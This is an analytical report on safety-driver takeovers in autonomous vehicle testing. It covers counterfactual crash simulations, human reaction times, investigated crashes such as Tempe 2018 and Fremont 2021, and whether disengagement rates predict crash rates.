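By the published numbers, takeovers could have caused at most 17 of the 19 actual contacts in supervised cars, because the other two would have been worse without the takeover. Even if takeovers had caused all 17, they would still have prevented more contacts (27) than they caused. The real number is probably much lower, because in most of the rear-end crashes the car was stopped or slowing gradually for traffic. This assumes that the simulations are right and that Waymo's count includes every contact that happened soon after a takeover. The paper doesn't say how soon after a takeover a contact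 had to happen to be counted.

To work out what would have happened without the takeover, a company would need to replay every crash that followed one, using the sensor log, the software version, the driver's steering and braking, and the time between takeover and impact. This could help settle cases like the September 2016 crash, in which the driver swerved back into an occupied lane.

*Waymo simulated driving behavior* applies a similar method to reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, all involving human drivers. The researchers put Waymo's system in the place of 52 road users who had started the conflict and 39 who had to respond to it. A test car's crashes should be easier to replay because the company has the sensor recordings and doesn't need to reconstruct the vehicles' movements.

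*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) also starts from recorded crashes, but grades the result by how close the vehicles come to colliding. Near-crashes, with a minimum time to collision of half a second or less, have their own category. Grading results this way would be useful for takeovers, since a crash the system would have avoided easily is much better evidence against the driver than one it would have avoided narrowly. However, the other vehicle in these simulations follows a fixed path and can't react, which is the problem Waymo's models of human behaviour are meant to solve.

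### How much the results depend on the models

In the 2020 paper, each simulated road user always responds to a given situation in the same way. Real people vary, and a following driver who would usually brake in time may be looking at a phone. A deterministic model based on a normal response would predict no contact, although the true risk of contact might be 5%. The model can also predict a contact that most real drivers would have avoided.

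These errors probably don't cancel out, because far more events had no simulated contact than had one. If one in 1,000 of Waymo's 29,000 or more harmless-looking disengagements would have ended in a contact because someone was distracted, that would add at least 29 contacts and double the simulated total. Schwall and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest giving each event a probability of contact instead of a yes or no. Waymo's 2016 report says its simulator could already create thousands of variations of an incident, with different speeds, angles and timing, so the company could presumably have published a range.

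Driverless operation provides a rough check on the simulations. The 46 contacts expected without takeovers in 6.1 million miles amount to 7.5 per million. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports 20 contacts in Waymo's first million driverless miles, none with a reported injury. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The simulations may have missed contacts, but Waymo was by then also operating in California, so different streets could also explain much of the gap.

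The choice of model can matter even more. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) examined one car braking in front of another, as in the crosswalk example. It reports that a pilot run with a standard model of the following driver produced no collisions, because that model keeps a very large gap. The researchers then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive across 700 scenarios. A company that used the standard model to replay takeovers could conclude that braking in front of other cars was almost never dangerous.

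Sometimes a person has to choose what the simulation assumes. In one of the Phoenix events, a vehicle was travelling the wrong way at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. This result depends on the other driver doing nothing to avoid the collision, which Waymo assumed because it thought the driver was badly impaired or fatigued. The assumption is reasonable, but with a different one the event might not have been counted.

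Outsiders can't test such choices, because Waymo owns the models and the driving logs. Waymo does its own checks. Kusano and colleagues report that when about 70 simulated scenarios were reproduced on a test track with soft mannequins, the simulator had predicted at least as many collisions as happened on the track. Repeating the full simulated test about ten times with the same software usually changed the collision scores by less than 1.5%. These checks are reassuring about how the simulator models the car, but they don't test whether the simulated humans are realistic, since a mannequin doesn't brake or swerve when a car surprises it.

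The same doubt applies to newer simulators that use AI to generate traffic. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman asks, "Where's the ground truth?" Waabi, a self-driving company, answers such doubts with a realism score of 99.7%, based on tests comparing how its vehicle drives in simulation and on the road. But a vehicle can drive the same way in both even if the simulated motorists around it don't behave like real ones.

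Independent researchers already have some of the tools for a better check. For example, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models how human drivers avoid collisions, and its code is public. With the logs of even a few hundred takeovers, researchers could replay each one with several models of human behaviour and see how often the simulated outcome changes.

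The result also depends on which version of the driving software is used in the replay. Waymo used the version that was running in the car at the time, so its 2020 figures describe the system of 2019. This is the right version for judging whether a takeover prevented a crash. Replaying the same events with newer software would test whether the takeover would still be necessary, but the result would probably be too favourable, because Waymo's engineers use these events to improve the software and then keep them as test cases.

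## How quickly and how well people take over

A takeover can prevent a crash only if the driver acts soon enough and correctly. The driver has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, move the controls and steady the car. California once collected reaction times that cover part of this sequence. Most of the evidence on the rest comes from simulators and from ordinary drivers.

### Five steps and how they fail

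Suppose a test car is heading towards a stopped lorry that its system has not detected. The driver first has to notice that the car isn't slowing. This is hard because at first the car behaves just as it would if it were about to brake. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) lists passive fatigue, distraction, over-reliance on automation and long hours at the wheel as the main threats to a safety driver's attention.

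The driver then has to understand the situation, which includes guessing what the system will do. Waiting another second to see whether it brakes leaves less road in which to react. The driver can also make the wrong decision. Swerving is safe only if the next lane is empty, and in the crash of 14 September 2016 it wasn't. When acting, the driver may press the brake too gently or press the accelerator by mistake. Finally, after avoiding the lorry, the driver may turn the wheel too far and drift out of the lane.

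In the simulator experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, but how well they drove after taking over depended more on their spare mental capacity.

### California's reaction times

California's early rules required companies to report the time between an alert from the system and the driver taking manual control. This measure cannot be used when a driver takes over without an alert. It also leaves out most of the time a driver would need to notice a problem unaided.

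Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports, which ran from September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times. Other companies that reported times gave upper bounds such as "under 1 second", which can't be used to calculate an average or a spread. A driver who reacted in 0.2 seconds and one who took 0.9 would have the same entry, although at 65 mph the second car would have travelled 67 feet further before its driver reacted.

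After system failures, Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to react in 165 cases (standard deviation 0.53), and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 seconds in 487 cases (standard deviation 0.90). Mercedes-Benz's standard deviation is larger than its mean, which implies a long tail of slow responses, since reaction times can't be negative. The most common reaction time on city streets was about 0.37 seconds, less than half the average.

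The paper's abstract mentions differences by cause and road type, but none was statistically significant. Of the 652 system failures, 639 happened on streets and only 13 on highways, where the average time was 1.00 second. Only 11 timed cases involved other road users, the group that would matter most for crashes.

Reaction times rose slightly as the companies accumulated miles. The correlation was 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, so miles driven accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either company. Dixit and colleagues attributed the rise to growing trust, but drivers, routes and alerts may also have changed over those months. They also linked trust to a correlation of 0.73 between manual and automatic disengagements per mile. However, they pooled two companies whose disengagement rates differed almost 900-fold, and a gap that large could produce the correlation even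 if drivers' trust never changed.

In 2019, Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi extended the work to the reports for 2014 to 2017. They examined how drivers responded in scenarios that ended in collisions and, separately, how long drivers took to respond to takeover requests, so the response times don't show how quickly anyone reacted before a crash. They apparently tested for the same experience effect, but the correlations for Waymo (−0.07) and Mercedes-Benz (0.30) were not significant.

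*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, summarises the 2019 timings for 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall mean was 1.14 seconds. If these takeovers include the 652 that Dixit and colleagues analysed, the other 491 averaged about 1.5 seconds. The often-quoted 0.83 seconds is therefore at the fast end even for trained drivers responding to an alert. Newer reports don't include reaction times, so they can't be used to update that figure.

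### How far the car travels in the meantime

Delays are usually longer in experiments. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the delay averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, many from simulators. The table shows how far a car travels at constant speed during each delay. The last column gives the additional distance it needs to stop if the driver then brakes hard, at 0.7 g, which slows the car by about 15 mph every second.

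| Speed | Distance in 0.83 s | Distance in 2.72 s | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 30 ft | 100 ft | 30 ft |
| 35 mph | 43 ft | 140 ft | 58 ft |
| 65 mph | 79 ft | 259 ft | 202 ft |

If the undetected lorry is 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 35 mph, a driver who needs 0.83 seconds to start braking stops with about 49 feet to spare. One who needs 2.72 seconds starts braking 10 feet from the lorry and hits it at about 32 mph. Both delays are measured from an alert, so a driver who gets no alert also loses whatever distance the car covers before the problem becomes apparent.

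Some of the gap between 0.83 and 2.72 seconds comes from how the experiments were run. Participants were often reading, watching a video or talking on the phone when the request to take over came. The setting also matters. A 2017 study by Eriksson and colleagues recorded 3.08 seconds on a road and 4.56 seconds in a simulator, with no distracting task in either. Researchers also end the measurement at different points, such as when a hand touches the wheel or when the driver first steers on purpose.

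### When nothing warns the driver

According to DEKRA, the vast majority of takeovers in real traffic apparently happen without a warning, although most research concerns takeovers with one. Most takeovers before the San Francisco crashes that Ren and colleagues analysed also happened without a warning, so California's reaction times, which cover takeovers after a warning, describe a kind that seldom comes before a collision.

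In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 people in a simulator in which the automation failed six times without warning, for example by not detecting a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds beforehand, but drivers still failed to take over in 14.5% of the events. The average takeover came only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. Drivers took over later when it was dark and when the hazard was hidden at first.

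Those results are probably too favourable. The simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%, and the researchers counted that as a success. At 35 mph, a car travels about 57 feet in 1.1 seconds, slightly less than the 58 feet it needs to stop, so some of these successes could have ended in collisions. The participants had also practised with one silent failure before the test.

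In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. They removed those that led into a planned turn, lane change or stop at a junction, leaving 6,206. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began braking or steering before the system disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second. If a crash happened in that interval, the log could show the system as engaged at impact even though the driver was already braking.

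Wang and Zhou also tracked time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on another vehicle at disengagement, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In cases with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

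This doesn't mean that the takeovers made things worse. The researchers selected cars that were still getting closer, so many would have had a lower time to collision a moment later whoever was driving. A driver can even be braking hard enough to avoid the crash while the figure falls. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the braking relative to the vehicle ahead, time to collision changes at this rate:

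d(TTC)/dt = −1 + sb/c²

Time to collision starts to rise only when the braking rate *b* exceeds c²/s, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. Steady braking at half that rate is enough to avoid contact. With a gap of 80 feet and a closing speed of 20 feet per second, the two thresholds are 5 and 2.5 feet per second squared. A driver who brakes steadily at 4 feet per second squared will avoid the other vehicle, though time to collision falls at first.

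To study what prompts drivers to take over, Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted a person would. Accounting for this difference improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, which leaves much of the decision unexplained.

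Many situations were urgent by the time the driver took over. Reviewers classed 323 takeovers as rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of these, time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In about 30%, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the system's recorded data, appeared there late or didn't match it. An alert is unlikely if the system hasn't registered the vehicle at all. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recreated two real crashes on a test track with two Level 2 cars, and neither car ever issued a takeover request.

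### Control after the takeover

Favaro, Eurich and colleagues measured how well people drive once they have control. Their 2019 study for the Mineta Transportation Institute, *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, began with 40 drivers in a simulator, four of whom dropped out with motion sickness. The other 36 first drove through an S-shaped curve by hand. Later, the automation switched off at 55 or 65 mph, just before an identical curve. A voice repeated "Danger! Take back control" and an icon lit up on the central console. The drivers had to stay in their lane.

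Every driver responded first by steering, most commonly after about 1.3 seconds. Drivers' maximum drift from the centre of the lane averaged 0.60 metres in the manual drive and 1.45 metres after the takeover. For the simulated car and lane, a drift of more than 0.85 metres put a wheel over the line, and 69% of the drivers left their lane.

Maximum drift averaged 0.91 metres at 55 mph and 1.99 metres at 65 mph. Geometry explains some of the increase. On a curve of constant radius, a car that goes straight on for a fixed time drifts in proportion to the square of its speed, which would add about 40%. The observed drift more than doubled, so the drivers may also have steered less well at the higher speed. But they drove the manual curve at around 60 mph, so the study can't separate the difficulty of taking over at 65 mph from the difficulty of driving the curve at that speed.

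About 78% of the drivers accelerated before they braked, one of them to nearly 90 mph. Of those who accelerated, about a third later remembered braking instead. All but one of the 36 drivers described their takeover as successful, including those who had left their lane. A crash report that relies on the driver's memory may therefore be wrong about what the driver did during the takeover.

The drivers over 55 did at least as well as the younger ones. The effect of time spent under automation is less clear. Favaro and colleagues report no significant trend in their summary, but their analysis found greater maximum drift after 20 to 30 minutes than after less than ten (p = 0.046 for the overall effect of time). The 36 drivers were split between three age groups, two speeds and three durations, so each combination had only two people.

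At low speed, an operator can often just slow down or stop. Grandhi and colleagues studied this on a campus shuttle from July to December 2023. They found that the shuttle's average speed between stops was about 55% lower when a disengagement occurred. Two unscheduled stops reduced it by about 52%. On most segments of the route, disengagements were associated with speeds 39% to 63% lower, but the estimates ranged from almost a standstill to higher speeds on a few segments.

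The shuttle's GPS recorded a position only when the vehicle stopped, so the study couldn't measure how quickly operators reacted or how sharply they braked. Some causes of disengagement also had little to do with danger. On one stretch, overgrown vegetation blocked the sensors and led to 22 disengagements in August, until the university trimmed the branches. The lower speed therefore mainly measures disruption.

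### What applies to trained test drivers

Test drivers should take over faster than most people in these experiments because they are supposed to be watching the road already and don't have to put down a phone and reorient themselves. They are also trained. Dixit and colleagues describe Google's training, which included a rain simulator and a traffic circle, and a 2019 best-practice guide from the AVSC, an industry safety consortium, recommends periodic re-evaluation as well as initial training. The 2.72-second average is therefore probably longer than an attentive test driver needs after an alert. Studies in Liang and colleagues' review recommend warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds in advance, but that advice is also meant for drivers who may be doing something else.

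However, the distances in the table and the danger of taking over at speed in a curve apply to everyone. Training doesn't give a driver more room when another car cuts in, which may be why impact so often comes immediately after a disengagement in California's crash reports. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes an experiment in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane when automation switched off without warning, and another in which even drivers who were watching the road strayed from their lane.

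Test drivers supervise for hours, day after day, which a half-hour simulator session barely captures. *A temporal analysis of safety drivers taking back control* (2019), a paper on Waymo's 2018 road tests, cites research suggesting that vigilance declines over time in such work. Better systems may make this worse by giving drivers less to do. Waymo's latest state figures work out to one legally defined disengagement per 19,000 test miles. At that rate, a driver who supervised 100 miles a day would have one about every 190 working days, though takeovers for minor reasons are more common. California's reaction times come from a period when Mercedes-Benz's drivers had a disengagement almost every mile, so we can't tell from them how quickly someone would react after months without one. Some of the best-known crashes in testing involved drivers who had stopped watching the road.

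## Investigated crashes in which a takeover failed, came late or caused harm

### Tempe, March 2018: the driver looked up too late

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its test driver had looked down at the centre console for five seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

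The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Driving system | Test driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Driving normally | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
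| 5.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | About 43 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
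| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Off | Brakes |

Steering disengaged the system, so this was a takeover, but at 39 mph the car travelled only about 14 inches between then and the impact.

The system detected the pedestrian early but never predicted her path correctly. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The one-second delay was meant to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the test driver to act during that second, but the system gave no alert until it was over.

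The delay may have made little difference, because Uber also limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly braking could increase. By a rough calculation from those limits, braking from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

An attentive driver could have stopped the car. It came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet away. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The driver could probably have braked even later, because the car still had about 120 feet at that deadline and needed only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph with the braking force that police measured at the site. When she looked up, the car was only about 60 feet away, too close to stop even if she had reacted instantly.

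The test driver started steering about a second after looking up, which is close to the average for test drivers responding to an alert. Her takeover was late because she hadn't been watching the road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. Earlier in the same trip, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later.

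The disengagement therefore came too late. The evidence for this is very strong, because the data record the timing to fractions of a second and an independent agency checked whether earlier braking would have worked.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision of drivers, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the video.

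Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. So the crash was probably preventable even without an earlier takeover.

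Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that triggered a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers before they test.

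Arizona didn't require disengagement reports, so there is none for this crash. The NTSB's summary describes the system as active at the time of the crash, but its timeline shows the driver disengaging it 0.02 seconds earlier, so either driving mode would have been defensible on California's form.

### Mountain View, October 2018: a takeover into a motorcycle's path

Seven months later, a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, was watching the road and reacted quickly, but hit a motorcyclist he hadn't seen. According to Waymo's collision report, the minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph on El Camino Real at 7:16 a.m. on 19 October when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get around a box truck. The test driver took over and started moving into the lane on the right. A motorcycle travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake the minivan. The two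 collided at the minivan's right rear corner, and the motorcyclist was injured and taken to hospital.

The report gives the order of events but no times. Judging by the speeds, the motorcycle was gaining on the minivan by about 10 feet per second. If both speeds were steady, it was only about 30 feet further back three seconds before the collision. The motorcycle had also been directly behind the minivan before moving right, so a driver looking left at the merging car could easily have missed it.

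Waymo's chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the driving system had been tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle. In Waymo's simulation, the system avoided a collision by slowing down and shifting slightly within its lane, so by the company's account the takeover caused the crash.

How convincing this claim is depends on which collision it refers to. The minivan hit the motorcycle because the minivan changed lanes. A simulation is hardly needed to conclude that the motorcycle would very probably have passed if the minivan had stayed in its lane.

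It is less certain whether the minivan would also have avoided the merging car. That car's driver was moving into the lane the minivan was leaving, and might have behaved differently if the minivan had stayed there. Waymo published neither the recording nor its assumptions about the other driver, and it used the result to argue for its technology. The claim is still plausible, because a car travelling at 21 mph can stop in about 21 feet if it brakes hard.

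The manoeuvre closely resembles the crash of 14 September 2016, in which a test driver also avoided a car coming from the left and moved into the path of a vehicle behind. The NTSB describes a related Uber case from before March 2018, in which an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane, steered away and hit a parked car. Hitting the parked car may have been a good outcome, since a head-on collision could have been far worse. Without a simulation, nobody can tell whether the system would have avoided both vehicles.

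Waymo's two accounts also describe the driver's motive differently. The collision report says he took over "out of an abundance of caution", while the chief executive wrote that the driver was trying to avoid what he thought would be a collision. This matters for the disengagement report because a purely precautionary takeover may fall outside California's legal definition of a disengagement.

The crash happened in the reporting year that ended in November 2018, but neither account mentions a disengagement entry for it. If Waymo applied the filter that Khan and colleagues describe, its simulation would have been a reason to leave the takeover out of its disengagement report. On the collision form, the box for conventional mode is ticked, which also hides the takeover.

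In its statement, Waymo apologised for the injury and said it was always working to improve its testing programme, but announced no specific change to how its drivers take over.

### Fremont, October 2021: a shutdown with nobody aboard

Automated driving can also end without anyone taking over. On 28 October 2021, a driverless car belonging to the developer Pony.ai crashed in Fremont, California. According to the collision report quoted by The Robot Report, the crash happened at 10:50 a.m., after the car had turned right and started changing lanes to the left.

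Pony.ai explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with NHTSA. A diagnostic check found a tiny discrepancy in location data, caused by computer rounding. The check registered the car as being in the wrong place and shut down the driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt.

There was no takeover, so the four relations apply only if they are extended to all disengagements. If they are, the disengagement caused the crash. The car's location was correct, and the system would presumably have completed the lane change if the check had not shut it down. This is Pony.ai's own account, but the company was admitting a defect to a regulator, and the short interval between the shutdown and the crash makes another cause unlikely.

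A test driver who was watching and got an alert might have prevented the collision, because two and a half seconds is longer than the average reaction time in California's early reports. But the car was changing lanes, and most drivers in Favaro and colleagues' simulator left their lane when automation switched off before a curve.

Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected vehicles the next day. In December, California suspended the company's driverless testing permit, the first time the state had done so, according to Insurance Journal's *California Halts Pony.Ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021). In February 2022, NHTSA told Pony.ai it believed the software had a safety defect, and the company filed the recall report in March. Reuters quoted the agency as calling this the first recall of an automated driving system. Separately, NHTSA opened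 an audit query into how Pony.ai had reported the crash under the Standing General Order.

California's forms also had no option that accurately described the car's mode at impact. According to Insurance Journal, the company's report described the car as operating in autonomous mode, but the system had shut down before the impact. Conventional mode would also have been wrong, because it requires a person at the controls.

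The shutdown should appear in the disengagement report for the year to November 2021. The recall report doesn't mention an entry, and it is debatable whether the legal definition required one. The check had signalled a failure, which suggests that the event counted. But for driverless cars the rule refers to deactivations needed for safety, and this one wasn't.

### Texas, 2025 and 2026: crashes after a remote operator took over

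More recently, takeovers probably caused harm in the two Tesla crashes in Austin, where remote operators drove one car into a fence and the other into a construction barricade. Both cars had already stopped when the operators took over, so unlike in the Mountain View crash, neither operator was reacting to an emergency.

In the January 2026 crash, the operator took over while the car was stopped and then drove straight ahead into a barricade, according to Tesla's narrative, quoted in TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). The system might eventually have set off again and hit the same barricade, so the case that the takeover caused the crash is slightly weaker than for the July 2025 crash, when the car would not move forward at all. Both conclusions rest on Tesla's descriptions, which give no times in seconds.

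The July crash also left the safety monitor with minor injuries, though the monitor did not go to hospital, according to Wired's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. Tesla reported no injuries from the January crash. Engadget reported that neither car was carrying passengers. According to TechCrunch, Tesla allows remote driving only below 10 mph. That limit reduces the harm a remote operator can do, but it evidently doesn't prevent collisions with fixed objects.

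Tesla's narratives state who was driving but not why the operators crashed. The cause could have been a poor camera view, delayed video or carelessness. Determining which would require the video the operator saw, the steering and pedal inputs, and the delay between the operator's commands and the car's response.

A third crash, in Houston, became public in July 2026. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that it involved a Model Y and appeared in one of four new crash reports from Tesla. The coded operator field that Electrek examined lists a remote driver only for this crash, so a count based on that field would miss the two Austin crashes.

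In November 2026, the newsletter writer Motorhead counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports (*Tesla FSD and Robotaxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). These may not be five more crashes of the same kind, because an operator could have intervened after a crash.

All three crashes happened in Texas, so California's disengagement reports have no entries for them. The federal order also doesn't cover a crash if a remote operator had been driving for more than 30 seconds before impact, with the driving system off the whole time.

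### From single cases to frequencies

A well-documented crash can prove that a type of failure happens. The Tempe crash proves that a test driver can take over too late to prevent a collision, and the Fremont crash proves that a false alarm can switch off a working automated driving system while the vehicle is moving. The Mountain View crash makes it very likely that a careful driver can cause one collision while trying to avoid another.

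These cases don't show how often takeovers fail, come late or cause harm, because people investigated them for their outcomes. The Tempe crash received a full federal investigation because someone died, while the same report covers Uber's collision with the parked car in one sentence. In Mountain View, the same swerve into an empty lane would have produced no collision report and at most one row in a disengagement report. Two of the 17 Tesla crashes in Austin that EVWire compiled followed a remote takeover, but the number of remote takeovers that ended safely is unknown.

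## Whether companies with fewer disengagements have fewer crashes

A company's disengagement rate could predict its crash rate even if takeovers never caused crashes. Poor software would give test drivers more reasons to take over and would also put the car in dangerous situations more often, so both rates would rise.

The disengagement rate could also fail to predict crashes, even if some takeovers cause them, because companies may differ in when they tell drivers to take over. Suppose two companies each test identical software for a million miles on the same streets. One tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they take over 500 times and have two crashes. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over only 200 times but have six crashes.

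### Four companies compared

Disengagement and crash rates can be roughly compared for four companies. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* gives their disengagement rates for the two years to November 2019. Song and colleagues give crash rates for 2015 to 2019, counting only crashes in which the autonomous system had been driving beforehand.

| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles, Dec 2017–Nov 2019 | Crashes, 2015–2019 | Crashes per million miles, 2015–2019 |
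|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | 63 | 15 |
| Cruise | 0.120 | 95 | 67 |
| Pony.ai | 0.225 | 2 | 10 |
| Zoox | 0.593 | 4 | 40 |

The rank correlation between the companies' disengagement rates and crash rates is exactly zero. That isn't strong evidence, because there are only four companies and two of them had very few crashes. Pony.ai had two crashes, so its underlying crash rate could be from about 1 to 38 per million miles, and Zoox's could be from 11 to 102.

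Waymo and Cruise had enough crashes for a meaningful comparison. Cruise's disengagement rate was about 46% higher than Waymo's, but its crash rate was more than four times as high. Based on disengagement reports alone, the two companies would have seemed fairly similar.

One weakness of this comparison is that it uses different years. Song and colleagues don't divide each year's crashes by company, so the companies can't be compared for 2019 alone, but the figures do limit how many crashes each could have had in the two years that the disengagement rates cover. All nine crashes in 2015 involved Google's cars, according to the list in Dixit and colleagues, so Waymo had at most 54 crashes in those two years, or 20 per million miles. Cruise had 95 crashes in all. Even if those included all 36 crashes in 2016 and 2017 and all seven that happened in any December, 52 would remain, or 41 per million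 miles. So Cruise crashed at least twice as often per mile as Waymo over the same two years.

Traffic probably explains part of the gap. Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, while Waymo tested mainly in Santa Clara County, where other road users have fewer chances to hit a test car.

The crash rate also depends heavily on other road users. In 155 of the 168 crashes that Song and colleagues studied, another road user hit the test car, while the test car hit a road user or an object in only ten. Better software may greatly reduce the need for takeovers without stopping distracted motorists from hitting the car at red lights. Software can still affect how often other drivers hit the car, because a car that brakes unexpectedly is easier to hit from behind. A disengagement rate would be most likely to predict crashes in which the test car hits something, but ten of those are too few to compare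 companies.

Song and colleagues add that these crash rates don't measure the driving systems' true safety, because human operators intervened. Takeovers that prevent crashes count as disengagements, so a company with cautious drivers could have a higher disengagement rate and a lower crash rate.

### Following the rates over time

Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Google, whose project became Waymo, reported 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles from September 2014 to November 2015, or 0.80 per 1,000 miles. Dixit and colleagues list nine crashes over those miles, or 21 per million miles. By 2017–2019 the disengagement rate had fallen almost tenfold. The crash rate fell by less than a third, to about 15 per million miles in 2016–2019, and even that drop could be chance because the first period had only nine crashes.

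Waymo's disengagement rate later got worse while its crash rate apparently improved. In *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, the technology writer Brad Templeton (2022) described a big drop in the distance Waymo's cars drove between disengagements. Waymo attributed the drop to a new Jaguar-based vehicle, and Templeton thought the move from Silicon Valley to San Francisco, where driving is harder, might also have contributed. He counted 23 collisions in 2.7 million miles, or 8.5 per million, well below the earlier rate of 15.

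Dixit and colleagues compared crashes with miles driven but did not test whether disengagements predict crashes. They found that more driving was associated with more crashes, with a correlation of 0.73 between the monthly figures. For Google alone, the correlation was 0.49, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). They also report a correlation of 0.98 between cumulative crashes and cumulative miles, but two running totals will nearly always correlate strongly because both can only rise.

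*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) covers far more driving, with about 39,000 disengagements in 14 million miles, mostly from 2019 to 2022. Its yearly totals work out to one disengagement every 157 miles in 2019, 286 in 2020, 869 in 2021 and 615 in 2022.

Toyota's research institute, Apple, Mercedes-Benz and Lyft account for 70% of the disengagements, and Waymo for less than 3%. If one of the first four stops testing or changes what it reports, the statewide rate can change a lot even if no car drives differently, so the apparent rapid progress and later setback may not reflect changes in driving. The largest category of causes, at 39%, is "operator takeover", which doesn't explain why the operator took over.

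The study's mileages for individual companies are too unreliable to compare with crash rates. It lists 11,234 miles for Cruise, which had driven more than a million by the end of 2019. Its figures for Waymo, Udelv, Pony.ai and Zoox add up to more than its total for all companies. Some mileages seem to come from dividing disengagements by a rounded rate. Zoox's 1,365,000 miles, for example, is exactly 273 divided by 0.0002.

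### What Nuro's fall might mean

Nuro, whose technology Uber plans to use in robotaxis, averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog took this as a sign that the technology wasn't ready, and wrote in its headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. But 646 miles was an average, not a maximum. If disengagements happened at random at the 2025 rate, about one in three 700-mile stretches would have none.

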